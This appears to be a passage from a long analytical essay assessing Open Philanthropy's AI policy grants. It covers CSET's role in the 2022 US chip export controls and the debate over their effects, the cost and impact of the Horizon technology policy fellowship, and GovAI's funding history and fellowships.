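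Murdick left in September 2025 after nearly five years in charge. Helen Toner, who had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, succeeded him as interim executive director (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025) and had the job permanently by July 2026. After a strategy review, CSET decided to concentrate on the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, a new project to extract information from scientific papers, and the risks of the most advanced AI.

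CSET's access to politicians seems to have survived the change of government. In 2025 its staff testified to committees of both houses of Congress, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at its October conference. Toner testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. In September 2026 CSET advertised for a research lead on national security applications of AI.

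## Whether CSET's chip research led to export controls, and whether that was good

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce required a licence for selling the best AI chips to anyone in China, and said it would normally refuse one. CSET had been publishing research on the chip supply chain since 2019, and several of its former staff had gone on to work on technology policy in the White House. If CSET helped bring about the rule, the rule is probably the largest effect of any AI policy grant Open Philanthropy made before 2023. It is also the hardest to judge, because well-informed people still disagree about whether the controls made the world safer.

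### What the rule restricted

Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained the rule that month in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. It had four main parts:

- **Chips.** The licence requirement covered any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. AI developers link thousands of such chips together. Chips for games consoles, which work alone, stayed legal.
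- **Chip design.** Foreign factories could no longer make high-end AI chips to Chinese designs, because the factories themselves depend on American machines and software.
- **Chip factories.** American firms could not supply China with machines for making advanced chips. For processors, this meant roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better, where a smaller number means a more advanced chip.
- **Machine parts.** American firms could not supply the components that China would need to build its own chipmaking machines.

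The rule also covered people. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that American citizens and green card holders now needed a licence to help with advanced chipmaking in China, which put staff already working there at immediate risk of breaking the law.

An earlier, narrower approach had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its fastest processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but according to Allen the centres kept getting them through shell companies. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" also gives its armed forces access to the best commercial technology. American officials decided that the only way to keep the chips from the Chinese military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

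### What CSET had recommended

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified photolithography as the point in the supply chain where China depended most on a few foreign companies. Photolithography is the step that uses light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each, and only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the next best. Khan, then a research fellow at CSET, thought China was very unlikely to build competitive machines within ten years. He argued that if the Netherlands, Japan and the United States all refused to sell China these machines, Chinese factories would eventually be limited to the 90-nanometre generation at best, far behind the 16 nanometres or less that leading AI chips required.

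Khan wanted China to keep buying its AI chips from America and its allies, who could then influence how China used them. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, another CSET paper, Flynn (2020) advised the government to control chipmaking machines first, because broad controls on the chips themselves would otherwise push China to make its own. He based this on the ban on Intel's processors, after which China used its own processors in the TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. Flynn thought the ban had helped the Chinese chip industry, while Allen thought it had failed to stop the imports.

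| Target | Advice in the two CSET papers | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Photolithography machines | America, the Netherlands and Japan should refuse to sell them | America acted before its allies had agreed |
| Other chipmaking machines | A second-best target, useful if the Dutch would not join | Blocked American machines for advanced chips |
| AI chips | Keep selling, except to dangerous users, until controls on machines are in place | Blocked the best chips for all of China at the same time |
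| General-purpose AI software and data | Leave alone | Left alone |

The rule followed CSET's advice closely on machines and software but went further on chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which Khan wrote in January 2021, recommended keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips. According to CSET's list of his work, Khan had also written about joint controls on both machines and advanced chips, so the idea was familiar at CSET. But a reader of these papers in 2021 would not have expected a ban on selling the best chips to every customer in China.

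### From CSET to the White House

CSET made its argument directly to Congress. In September 2020 Matheny, then its director, urged the House Budget Committee to support joint controls on chipmaking machines, and Khan testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 2021. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report that same month. According to the law firm MassPoint, the report recommended that America impose controls both alone and with allies, especially on chipmaking machines. Matheny was a member of the commission, so its support was not independent of CSET's. But Eric Schmidt chaired it, and it had its own staff and standing with Congress.

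Matheny joined the White House in March 2021. In April, Khan became a director at the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on alliances and AI at CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Chris McGuire, the commission's former director of research, joined Chhabra's team.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did there, in a history of Biden's China policy that draws on interviews with his officials. It reports that many of his top technology advisers had formed their views on chips and AI at institutes such as CSET. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for weak points in China's supply and legal means of using them. The NSC's most senior committee had approved an internal strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready by late that year.

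The decision then took most of another year. The Treasury thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, which would give America bargaining power. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, leaned the same way. The NSC, the Pentagon and the State Department wanted tighter limits, and Biden sided with them. Flynn's paper would have supported the Treasury's position on chips and the NSC's on chipmaking machines, so CSET's writing can't have settled the argument, and its former staff had more effect by taking part in the debate.

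These officials have reasons to take credit for the controls and to call them a success. But the account is better evidence of influence than the citations and briefings that CSET reports, because it places former CSET staff at each stage of the drafting and describes their opponents.

### The other causes, and CSET's share

Much of the legal and administrative basis for the controls existed before CSET did. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the president broad power over exports, and the Commerce Department asked for comments on controls for AI that November, two months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant. The first Trump administration had cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and then cut Huawei off from American chip technology. Allen describes the October rule's method of restricting foreign factories as very similar to the one that had crippled Huawei's chip design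 business. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China’s Access to Chip Technology*, made the same comparison in the New York Times the day the rules were announced, but reported that they were far wider and more coherent.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted the United States to keep the largest possible lead over China in chips. American policy had traditionally tried to keep China about two generations behind, and the commission had asked for a lead of at least two. NSC officials reasoned that China could soon combine many older chips to match a few new ones, so a fixed lead no longer guaranteed much of an advantage. The Pentagon also saw the matter as urgent, because it believed that China's armed forces were catching up.

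Events determined when the US imposed the export controls. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles over the island and broke off several lines of contact with Washington. One official told Carnegie that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Commerce, also chose not to wait for the Netherlands and Japan. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, he said national security required the rule at that time.

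Some tightening of chip exports was likely regardless of who had worked at CSET, because China policy had hardened in both parties, the Huawei measures offered a model, and the Pentagon wanted action. CSET more plausibly influenced the rule's scope and design, particularly the focus on chipmaking machines and the decision to target AI computing power. It may also have brought the rule forward. The rule came nearly two months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI companies believed that more computing power would keep producing much better systems, according to *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. Without advisers who already believed this, the controls might well have come in 2023 or 2024 instead.

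Khan's career is the best evidence that CSET made a difference. The White House might well have hired Matheny anyway. But Khan, who has degrees in physics, had been an intellectual property lawyer for about a decade before CSET paid him to study chips full time. Without that job, he probably would not have been at the NSC in 2021 with two years of research on this subject. CSET deserves a substantial minority of the credit or blame for the design of the rule, and much less for the decision to confront China.

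### Whether the controls slowed China

NSC officials believed that AI systems improve steadily as developers use more computing power, and that the amount they use grows exponentially. An example with invented numbers shows what the controls could achieve if the officials were right. Suppose the computing power behind leading American systems doubles every year, and the controls hold Chinese developers to a quarter of it. China is then two doublings, or two years, behind. If smuggling raises its share to a half, the lag falls to one year. Each further doubling of China's share, from smuggled or home-made chips, removes another year. Even leaky controls therefore delay China, but they never secure a permanent lead, and the lag shrinks whenever China's supply grows faster than America's.

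Large numbers of advanced chips still reached China under the early controls, some of them legally. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading open model in May 2024, reportedly trained on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before October 2022. Its later R1 model was so good that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1% in one day. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded its limits on both computing power and connection speed, so a powerful chip with slower connections could remain legal. DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls did not keep Chinese companies from building excellent models, but weak evidence about what properly enforced controls would do.

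Allen warned in 2022 that Chinese companies could buy extra chips for their foreign data centres and smuggle them home, and that Congress had not given the enforcement agency enough money for its new job. Smuggling has continued, and Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain where they are supposed to be. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling has undermined enforcement, and that the controls rest on an outdated view of AI progress as a matter of hardware. If developers can improve AI systems with cleverer methods, a country with fewer chips falls less far behind than in the example above.

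China's own chip industry has grown, as Flynn feared. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, though the Trump administration had tried to keep the company and its manufacturer from going beyond 10 nanometres, according to CSIS. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and blames the controls for creating the industry they were meant to stop. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, an advocacy paper for a total ban on sales, says that Chinese production is still severely constrained and at least one generation behind. Both can be right, because Huawei's revenue can grow by 60% in a year while Chinese production still falls far short of demand.

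Huawei's growth would count against the controls only if China would otherwise have kept buying American chips. Biden's officials thought it would soon have stopped, because Xi Jinping had already decided to replace foreign technology. The Treasury thought American sales could delay this. China was subsidising its own chip factories years before the 2022 rule, which supports the officials' view, but losing access to Nvidia gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's chips than any subsidy could. The rule met part of Flynn's condition by blocking American chipmaking machines as well as chips. However, China had been buying machines far faster than its market needed, and America's allies had not yet restricted theirs. CSET's three years of public papers may have given Beijing some extra warning, though the attack on Huawei was a much clearer one.

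### The second Trump administration's changes

In its first months the new administration put about 80 more Chinese firms on a restricted list and effectively banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss as a result. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology policy think tank, objected that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for the research that keeps them ahead.

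The administration then loosened its limits on chip sales, while tightening the rules on supplying machines to the Chinese factories of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix. Liza Tobin, who directed China policy at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that the sales had given China "a bridge" until it could make advanced chips itself. Flynn's papers had treated such sales as a way to keep China dependent. Flynn was writing in 2020, when an extra shipment of chips seemed unlikely to change who led in AI, whereas Tobin was speaking after DeepSeek's emergence, when computing power seemed more valuable.

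ITIF's argument has weakened since. CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, finds that factories cannot make AI chips fast enough to meet demand, so each chip sold to China is one fewer for American and allied buyers. Nvidia therefore loses little revenue by refusing Chinese customers, because others will buy the chips. ITIF's argument about lost research money would apply again if the shortage ended.

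These reversals also affect how much credit the original policy deserves, because controls that gain two years under one president are less valuable if the next allows the chips to be sold. A private funder cannot hold a government to its policy. In 2026 the controls were still in place after a change of president, but in a form that few of their designers would have chosen.

### The charge of feeding a rivalry

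*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, makes the harshest case against CSET's role. It describes CSET as a think tank aligned with effective altruism and says the October bans gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. On this view, donors who feared an AI catastrophe funded people who presented AI as an arms race, and so increased the hostility that makes a catastrophe more likely.

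It is too strong to say that CSET directed the policy, since the Treasury resisted it for months and the president had to settle the matter. The charge about rivalry is harder to dismiss. Open Philanthropy had hoped that CSET would moderate Washington's race for technological superiority, but the policy most closely linked to CSET, which its alumni helped to shape, aimed for the largest possible lead. According to Carnegie, Biden's officials saw restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence.

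The controls also reached far beyond weapons. Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, told Palmer (2023) in *'An Act of War'* that the government had picked areas in which China "should not advance", and that these were the areas that would drive future economic growth. China's foreign ministry accused America of hobbling Chinese companies. Chinese officials therefore had some evidence that Washington wanted to hold back the whole economy, not only the army.

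It is much harder to say how much the controls worsened relations overall. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had already caused what Carnegie calls the most dangerous crisis of Biden's presidency with China, and Beijing had frozen military and climate talks two months before the rule. Carnegie's interviewees listed the chip controls as one of three serious disagreements that year, alongside Taiwan and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The controls increased distrust, but Biden and Xi still met in Bali five weeks after the rule, agreed to resume talks on several subjects and set up a private channel between senior advisers.

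Defenders of the controls say they give the US time and leverage. CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most computing power will have the most say over the rules for using AI. Chhabra, who now runs national security policy at Anthropic, has continued to argue for an American lead, for example in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. For someone worried about catastrophe, a lead is useful if the leader can slow down for safety tests without being overtaken. But if the leader uses a two-year lead to build more powerful systems as quickly as possible, the world is no safer and the rival is more frightened.

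*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a scholarly article, examines the Cold War controls that America and its allies imposed on the Soviet Union, which are the nearest thing to a historical test. The Pentagon official in charge of them estimated in 1978 that they had helped give America a lead of two to five years in electronics. The CIA soon found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected. The list of banned goods kept growing, and allies resented it. The Soviet Union also failed to use much of the technology it obtained well, whereas Chinese companies have learned from theirs and improved on it. If the Cold War controls delayed a rival that was bad at copying by a few years, the present ones will probably delay China by less.

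### What people could have foreseen in 2019

Most of the drawbacks of export controls had already been described in print. In August 2019, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) warned in *Export Controls in the Age of AI* that controls could stoke hostility, offend allies and damage the industry they were meant to protect. All three were affiliated with GovAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. They cited satellites, which America put under strict controls in 1999. America's share of the world market for satellite components fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, though the controls can explain only part of a fall that began four years earlier. They accepted that chipmaking equipment was an exception, because a few democracies controlled the supply.

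CSET knew these arguments. Flynn had commented on the GovAI article, and he thanked Leung in his own paper. Khan wrote that controls on machines would cost equipment makers revenue in the short run, might lead some to move abroad, and could provoke China to retaliate. He promised a later study of these effects. In 2020 Flynn added the risk that China would develop substitutes for American chips. Smuggling was already a known risk because of what had happened to Intel's processors.

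The trouble with allies was milder than Leung and colleagues feared. Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls by early 2023. Kilcrease (2025) called this a political success in *Choking on Export Controls?*, although neither country matched every American measure, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese factories.

Nobody at CSET could have known in 2019 that the rule would arrive weeks before a surge in demand for AI, or that a later president would let some of the restricted chips be sold to China. The surge made computing power far more valuable, which increased both the benefit of the controls and China's reason to resent them. An analyst in 2019 could have listed nearly all the ways the policy might go wrong, but could not have said how much each would matter. More research might have reduced that uncertainty but would not have removed it.

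### What this means for the grant

Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant, drew up a list of promising policies in April 2023, after the export control rule was finished. He was undecided whether the controls helped and left them off the list.

The value of CSET's influence depends on whether the controls were good, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose CSET made the controls 20 percentage points more likely, and that they are worth 100 units if good and −100 if bad. If the chance that they are good is 60%, CSET's contribution has an expected value of 0.2 × (60 − 40) = 4 units. At 50% the expected value is zero, and at 40% it is −4. Doubling CSET's influence to 40 points would double both the gain at 60% and the loss at 40%. Proof that CSET had more influence than people thought would therefore not show that the grant was good.

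The evidence up to 2026 supports a somewhat better than even chance that the export controls were good. They have limited China's supply of the best chips and of the machines for making them, and the worst fears about allies did not come true. But they also encouraged Chinese substitutes, gave Beijing a lasting grievance, and gained time that nobody was obliged to use for safety. The estimate depends most on how dangerous a closer race between America and China would have been without the controls, and specialists are as divided on that as they were when Muehlhauser made his list.

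## What the policy fellowships achieved

CSET affected the chip controls mainly through former staff who went to work in the White House. The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which opened to applicants in the summer of 2021, was meant to produce such moves. It trained people who knew about AI or biotechnology, helped them find posts in Congress, a federal agency or a Washington think tank, and paid them while they worked there.

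Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for the fellowship in 2019, while hiring for CSET. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity that could receive grants, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Muehlhauser was the programme officer. In *AMA The New Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2021), an online question session, the organisers said they expected Open Philanthropy to fund more fellowships like this. They thought the obstacles might be a lack of suitable applicants or, more likely, a lack of people to run such a time-consuming programme, and did not mention a lack of money.

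### From a trial to the Horizon Institute

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for the first class. The money paid the 15 fellows and some of their hosts, and covered the cost of running the programme. The Washington Examiner mistakenly calls it seed funding for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which later took over the fellowship. Horizon's own start-up grant came later and was four times as large.

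That grant was $11,837,990 from Good Ventures. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on American tax filings, dates it to 2023. Horizon's own accounts, as reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, point to 2022, when its revenue was $11,937,990, exactly the Good Ventures grant plus the $100,000 that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave that year. The funder therefore made its larger grant within about six months of the first fellows starting work. By then it knew that the program could find applicants and hosts, but it could not yet know what the fellows would achieve.

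### How someone becomes a fellow

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for applications to the second class, required most applicants to have several years of professional experience and some expertise in AI, biosecurity or a related technology. Recent graduates could apply to be junior fellows at think tanks, and no applicant needed policy experience. Applicants sent a CV, short answers and a 500-word essay, plus a writing sample if they wanted a think tank placement. By 2025 Horizon was also using interviews and paid work tests, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025), a job advertisement.

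In 2021 Open Philanthropy was "particularly excited" to support people who shared its interest in the long-term effects of a few technologies. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for ideology. If both statements are accurate, the selection rule changed when the programme became independent.

Fellows going to agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, at seven to ten hours a week, so they could keep their jobs or continue their degrees. Those going to Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation. Finalists then looked for a host. Staff introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whom to take. Anyone who found no host within two months, or three weeks for Congress, left the programme.

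The standard pay was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care and smaller sums for moving and training. For the 2026 class, standard pay was $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows. Zwetsloot kept salaries well below those at technology companies because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary.

Government offices, unlike think tanks, need legal authority to accept a worker whom somebody else pays. For federal agencies, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act provides it. Agencies can borrow people from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension, and the two sides agree on who bears the cost, which for these fellows is Horizon. The Act deals with agencies, although the Washington Examiner describes it as covering Congress as well. Members of Congress take outside fellows under the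 ethics rules of their own chambers.

### How many fellows, at what cost

Ten of Horizon's first 15 fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, according to Open Philanthropy. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity, not AI. Since then Horizon has mostly advertised running totals, which don't show the size of each class. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, counted more than 50 fellows by January 2025. The most recent total is in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026), a notice for students that reprints Horizon's description.

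| Date | Fellows so far | Former fellows who stayed in policy |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 15 | nobody had finished |
| About 2024 | more than 50 | 100%, in policy or public service |
| Mid-2025 | more than 85 | 100%, counting graduate study |
| July 2026 | more than 100 | over 90%, in full-time policy and government jobs |

All the figures after 2022 apparently come from Horizon. Founders Pledge interviewed several fellows and other people who work in policy, but it does not seem to have traced every former fellow itself. The drop from 100% to over 90% may only reflect a stricter definition, since the last figure leaves out people who went on to graduate school. "Policy" is also a loose category that can include think tanks as well as government departments.

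Founders Pledge also reports that Horizon has placed 100% of its fellows, but applicants officially become fellows only after finding a host, so the figure is 100% by definition. The share of finalists who find a host is more informative, and in the first year it was 15 out of 15.

The first class cost about $191,000 per fellow. At the following year's pay rates, a full year of salaries and allowances for all 15 fellows would have cost about $1.75 million, or about 61% of the grant. The rest covered staff, training and other costs.

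Horizon's spending rose from $222,005 in 2022, when it had two employees, to $4.2 million in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024. Including the first class, the programme had cost about $12.6 million by the end of 2024. Dividing that by the 85 fellows of mid-2025 gives $148,000 each, which is too low because some of them had barely started by the end of 2024. Dividing by Founders Pledge's count of 50 fellows gives $251,000, which is probably too high. Horizon also spends money on workshops, career guides and grants to other fellowships. A fair estimate is therefore roughly $200,000 a fellow.

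### What the fellows did

In the most concrete example, a member of the first class helped run the health department's programme of free home Covid tests and masks. The fellow worked from a new office that, according to Zwetsloot, might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. The work had a clear purpose, and the public benefited within months.

The AI examples mostly show where people worked. In the summer of 2022, Max Katz, a physicist, left the chip company Nvidia to join Senator Martin Heinrich's office, where he also supported the Senate's AI caucus. This gave Heinrich a technical adviser before ChatGPT's release and about a year before he helped lead the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation. Lisa Einstein, who had just studied computer science and international policy at Stanford, joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal networks. The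 agency made her its first chief AI officer in August 2024.

Both of the later fellows who worked on chip export controls received offers to stay in government. While Senator Jim Banks was hosting a fellow, his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China, but nobody has confirmed that the fellow worked on them. For readers who doubt that the controls were good, these examples may count against the programme.

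None of this shows that a fellow changed an office's decision. Zwetsloot expects many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", because they depend on whether enough people in government can answer questions about technology. That is a reasonable goal, but it would be hard to show that the programme had failed to meet it.

### Older schemes that did much the same

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has paid scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and now places fellows in federal agencies too. TechCongress has placed technologists with members of Congress since 2016. In 2021 Open Philanthropy's organisers expected their programme to resemble these two closely, with similar training, help with matching, and host offices. They added a think tank track and a preference for people who shared the funder's concerns.

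These schemes made the new one less risky, because they had already shown that government offices would take scientists on these terms. One question is why Open Philanthropy did not simply pay them to take more people. Horizon did something similar in 2023, when it gave $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the AAAS and $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. At Horizon's own pay rates, the TechCongress grant would have covered about two fellows for a year.

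A separate programme mainly gave its funder control over what fellows worked on and who was chosen. An AAAS fellow may work on water quality or cancer research, and the association has no reason to prefer an applicant who worries about AI. That control is an advantage for a funder interested in catastrophic risk, and it is also why critics objected to the programme.

### Who would have gone into policy anyway

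At least seven of the first 15 fellows had already worked for the federal government or a Washington policy organisation. Joseph Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation and then lobbied for psychologists on subjects including AI. Krystal Jackson had already held a fellowship at CSET, which became her host. Jess Rogers had worked on arms control at the State Department. Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to have no policy experience. Fellows with such experience might well have found similar work without its help.

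The difference was probably larger for Katz, and for Matt O'Shaughnessy, who went to the Carnegie Endowment just after finishing a doctorate in machine learning. Founders Pledge reports that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. But applicants to a policy fellowship aren't typical of AI researchers. Brian O'Neil, for example, had gone back to university for a "policy-minded pivot" before his 2025 fellowship, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

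All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But people tend to speak well of a programme that has just given them a salary and a career, and few can say reliably what they would otherwise have done. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers.

The uncertainty makes a big difference to what the funder pays for each person who would not otherwise have been in policy. The table shows this amount, assuming that each fellow costs $191,000 and 90% stay in policy.

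| Share who would have entered policy anyway | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|
| 0% | $213,000 |
| 30% | $319,000 |
| 60% | $638,000 |
| 80% | $1.9 million |

This leaves out the value of the work fellows do during the fellowship and the benefit of bringing someone into government a few years sooner. It also leaves out displacement. A fellow is an extra worker for an office, but a former fellow who takes a permanent job usually fills a post that another applicant would have filled. The government then gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, which may be large for a post that requires an understanding of machine learning and small for most others.

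### How to measure the effect

Horizon could measure its effect on careers if it awarded some places by lottery. Each year it would accept the strongest finalists, then draw lots among, say, the next 20 for the last ten places. Five years later it would compare where the ten winners and the ten rejected finalists were working. The comparison should include rejected finalists who went to TechCongress or joined an agency directly, because the aim is to learn what people do when Horizon turns them down.

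The size of the effect determines how long this would take. Suppose 90% of the winners are working in policy five years later. If only 50% of the losers are, a study needs about 17 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, which would take two years with ten winners and ten losers a year. If 75% of the losers are, it needs about 97 people in each group, or ten years of lotteries. A programme of this size could therefore detect a very large effect on careers but would have difficulty confirming a moderate one.

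Horizon could run a cheaper study without a lottery by looking up the finalists it has narrowly rejected since 2022 and comparing them with those it narrowly accepted. The two groups would differ slightly in ability, but much less than fellows differ from AI researchers in general. A researcher could also compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that interviewed one but lost out to another office, to see whether the hosts held more hearings on AI or later hired technical staff of their own.

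### Whether it was a good bet

The first class cost roughly $2.9 million, less than 3% of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET. Open Philanthropy learned that suitable people would apply and that government offices and think tanks wanted them, and it had 15 people in place several months before ChatGPT. If four in five of them would have gone into policy anyway, the grant produced one or two additional specialists, along with the 15 fellows' work. That would be a disappointing result but a small loss, and on more favourable assumptions the grant looks cheap.

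Because Horizon started early, it could also respond quickly. In July 2026 it opened a special fellowship for specialists in AI and cybersecurity, as the government looked for people to deal with the security risks of the newest models. Applications closed on 22 July (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). A new nonprofit would have had to build its training and its contacts with host offices first.

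The case for having spent much more on each class is weaker. Founders Pledge calls Horizon's work highly scalable, but at the end of 2024 Horizon held $19.9 million, nearly four times its spending that year. Some of that was probably for fellows it had already promised to pay. Still, a lack of money evidently did not keep the classes small, which fits the organisers' expectation in 2021 that staff would be the main limit.

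Open Philanthropy could more easily have started sooner. Zwetsloot had seen the need by 2019, and the AAAS and TechCongress had already shown how to meet it. A class of the same size starting in 2019 would have cost about $3 million, and its members would have had three more years of experience when Congress turned to AI in 2023.

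## What GovAI and its alumni contributed

The political scientist Allan Dafoe was training people to work on AI policy several years before Horizon placed its first fellow. His small research group at Oxford became GovAI. Open Philanthropy gave the group a small fraction of what it gave CSET, but several people who now run AI policy organisations or advise governments worked at GovAI early in their careers.

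### From Yale to Oxford to independence

GovAI (2026) dates its founding to 2016, when the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games. Open Philanthropy made its first grant a year after the work began, giving $299,320 in July 2017 to Yale, where Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor. According to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*, the money paid for two full-time research assistants, travel, and Dafoe's costs while he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another grant followed when he moved to Oxford. In a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described a group of "almost a dozen".

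| Date | Paid to | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Yale | $299,320 | Dafoe's research and two assistants |
| 2018 | Oxford | $429,770 | Dafoe's research at FHI |
| May 2020 | GovAI, through another charity | $450,000 | visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
| December 2021 | GovAI, through another charity | $2,537,600 | two years of research and training |
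| About 2022 | GovAI | $69,732 | a workshop on computing power and a research assistant |
| **Total** | | **$3,786,422** | |

CSET received about 28 times as much, though this somewhat overstates the gap because some of GovAI's money came through FHI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* records $12.25 million committed to FHI from July 2018, partly to attract and keep staff for the GovAI programme. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 account, Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of that award, or at most $4.3 million, supported AI governance. GovAI's total before 2023 was therefore probably no more than about $8 million, plus an unknown part of an earlier grant to FHI. CSET still received about 13 times as much.

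GovAI had little funding to rely on besides Open Philanthropy's. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe also thanked the Future of Life Institute and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund arranged a gift of $17,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI*.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021, which turned out to be good timing. In 2020 the philosophy faculty, which housed FHI, had stopped it from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. If GovAI had stayed, it could hardly have grown as it did. Open Philanthropy had given far more money to FHI than to GovAI directly, including another $3.1 million in 2021 for early-career researchers. FHI's former staff kept their training after it closed, but its closure shows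 that a dispute with the host university can end an institute even when the funder was right about its research.

Open Philanthropy was still funding Oxford in March 2025, when it granted the university $5.4 million over four years for a technical programme at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. That is more than the total it gave directly to Dafoe's group before 2023.

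### Why Dafoe valued people over papers

In *AI Governance* (September 2020), Dafoe explained what he thought such a group was for by contrasting two ways of valuing research. On the "product" model, a funder pays for an answer, such as a report on whether to license AI developers, and the research is worth as much as the answer. On the "field-building" model, the research also trains the researcher, brings new expertise to the subject, gives thoughtful people standing with officials, and helps an institute identify good junior researchers. Dafoe estimated that these other benefits made up most, perhaps 80%, of the value of AI governance research.

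Jeffrey Ding's career illustrates the idea. In 2018, as a student at Oxford, he wrote a GovAI report on China's plans for AI. Its facts about Chinese companies soon went out of date, but Ding kept the knowledge and contacts he gained by writing it. He is now a professor at George Washington University who studies how technology affects the balance of power between America and China, and he sits on GovAI's board.

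Like other capacity grants, research of this kind suits a funder that does not know which policies are good, because a project that reaches the wrong answer can still produce a capable researcher. The argument also addresses Muehlhauser's complaint that few people could do useful research without close direction. But it makes a grant hard to judge, because if Dafoe's 80% estimate is right, the papers account for only a fifth of the grant's value. The best available check is what the researchers went on to do.

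### The fellowships

GovAI had a fellowship by 2019, and Dafoe invited newcomers to apply in *GovAI Annual Report 2019*. In the current version, the Seasonal Fellowship, fellows spend three months on a supervised research project of their choice, attend seminars and question sessions with experts, and meet people who work in the field.

| Year | Applications | Fellows | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
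| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% |

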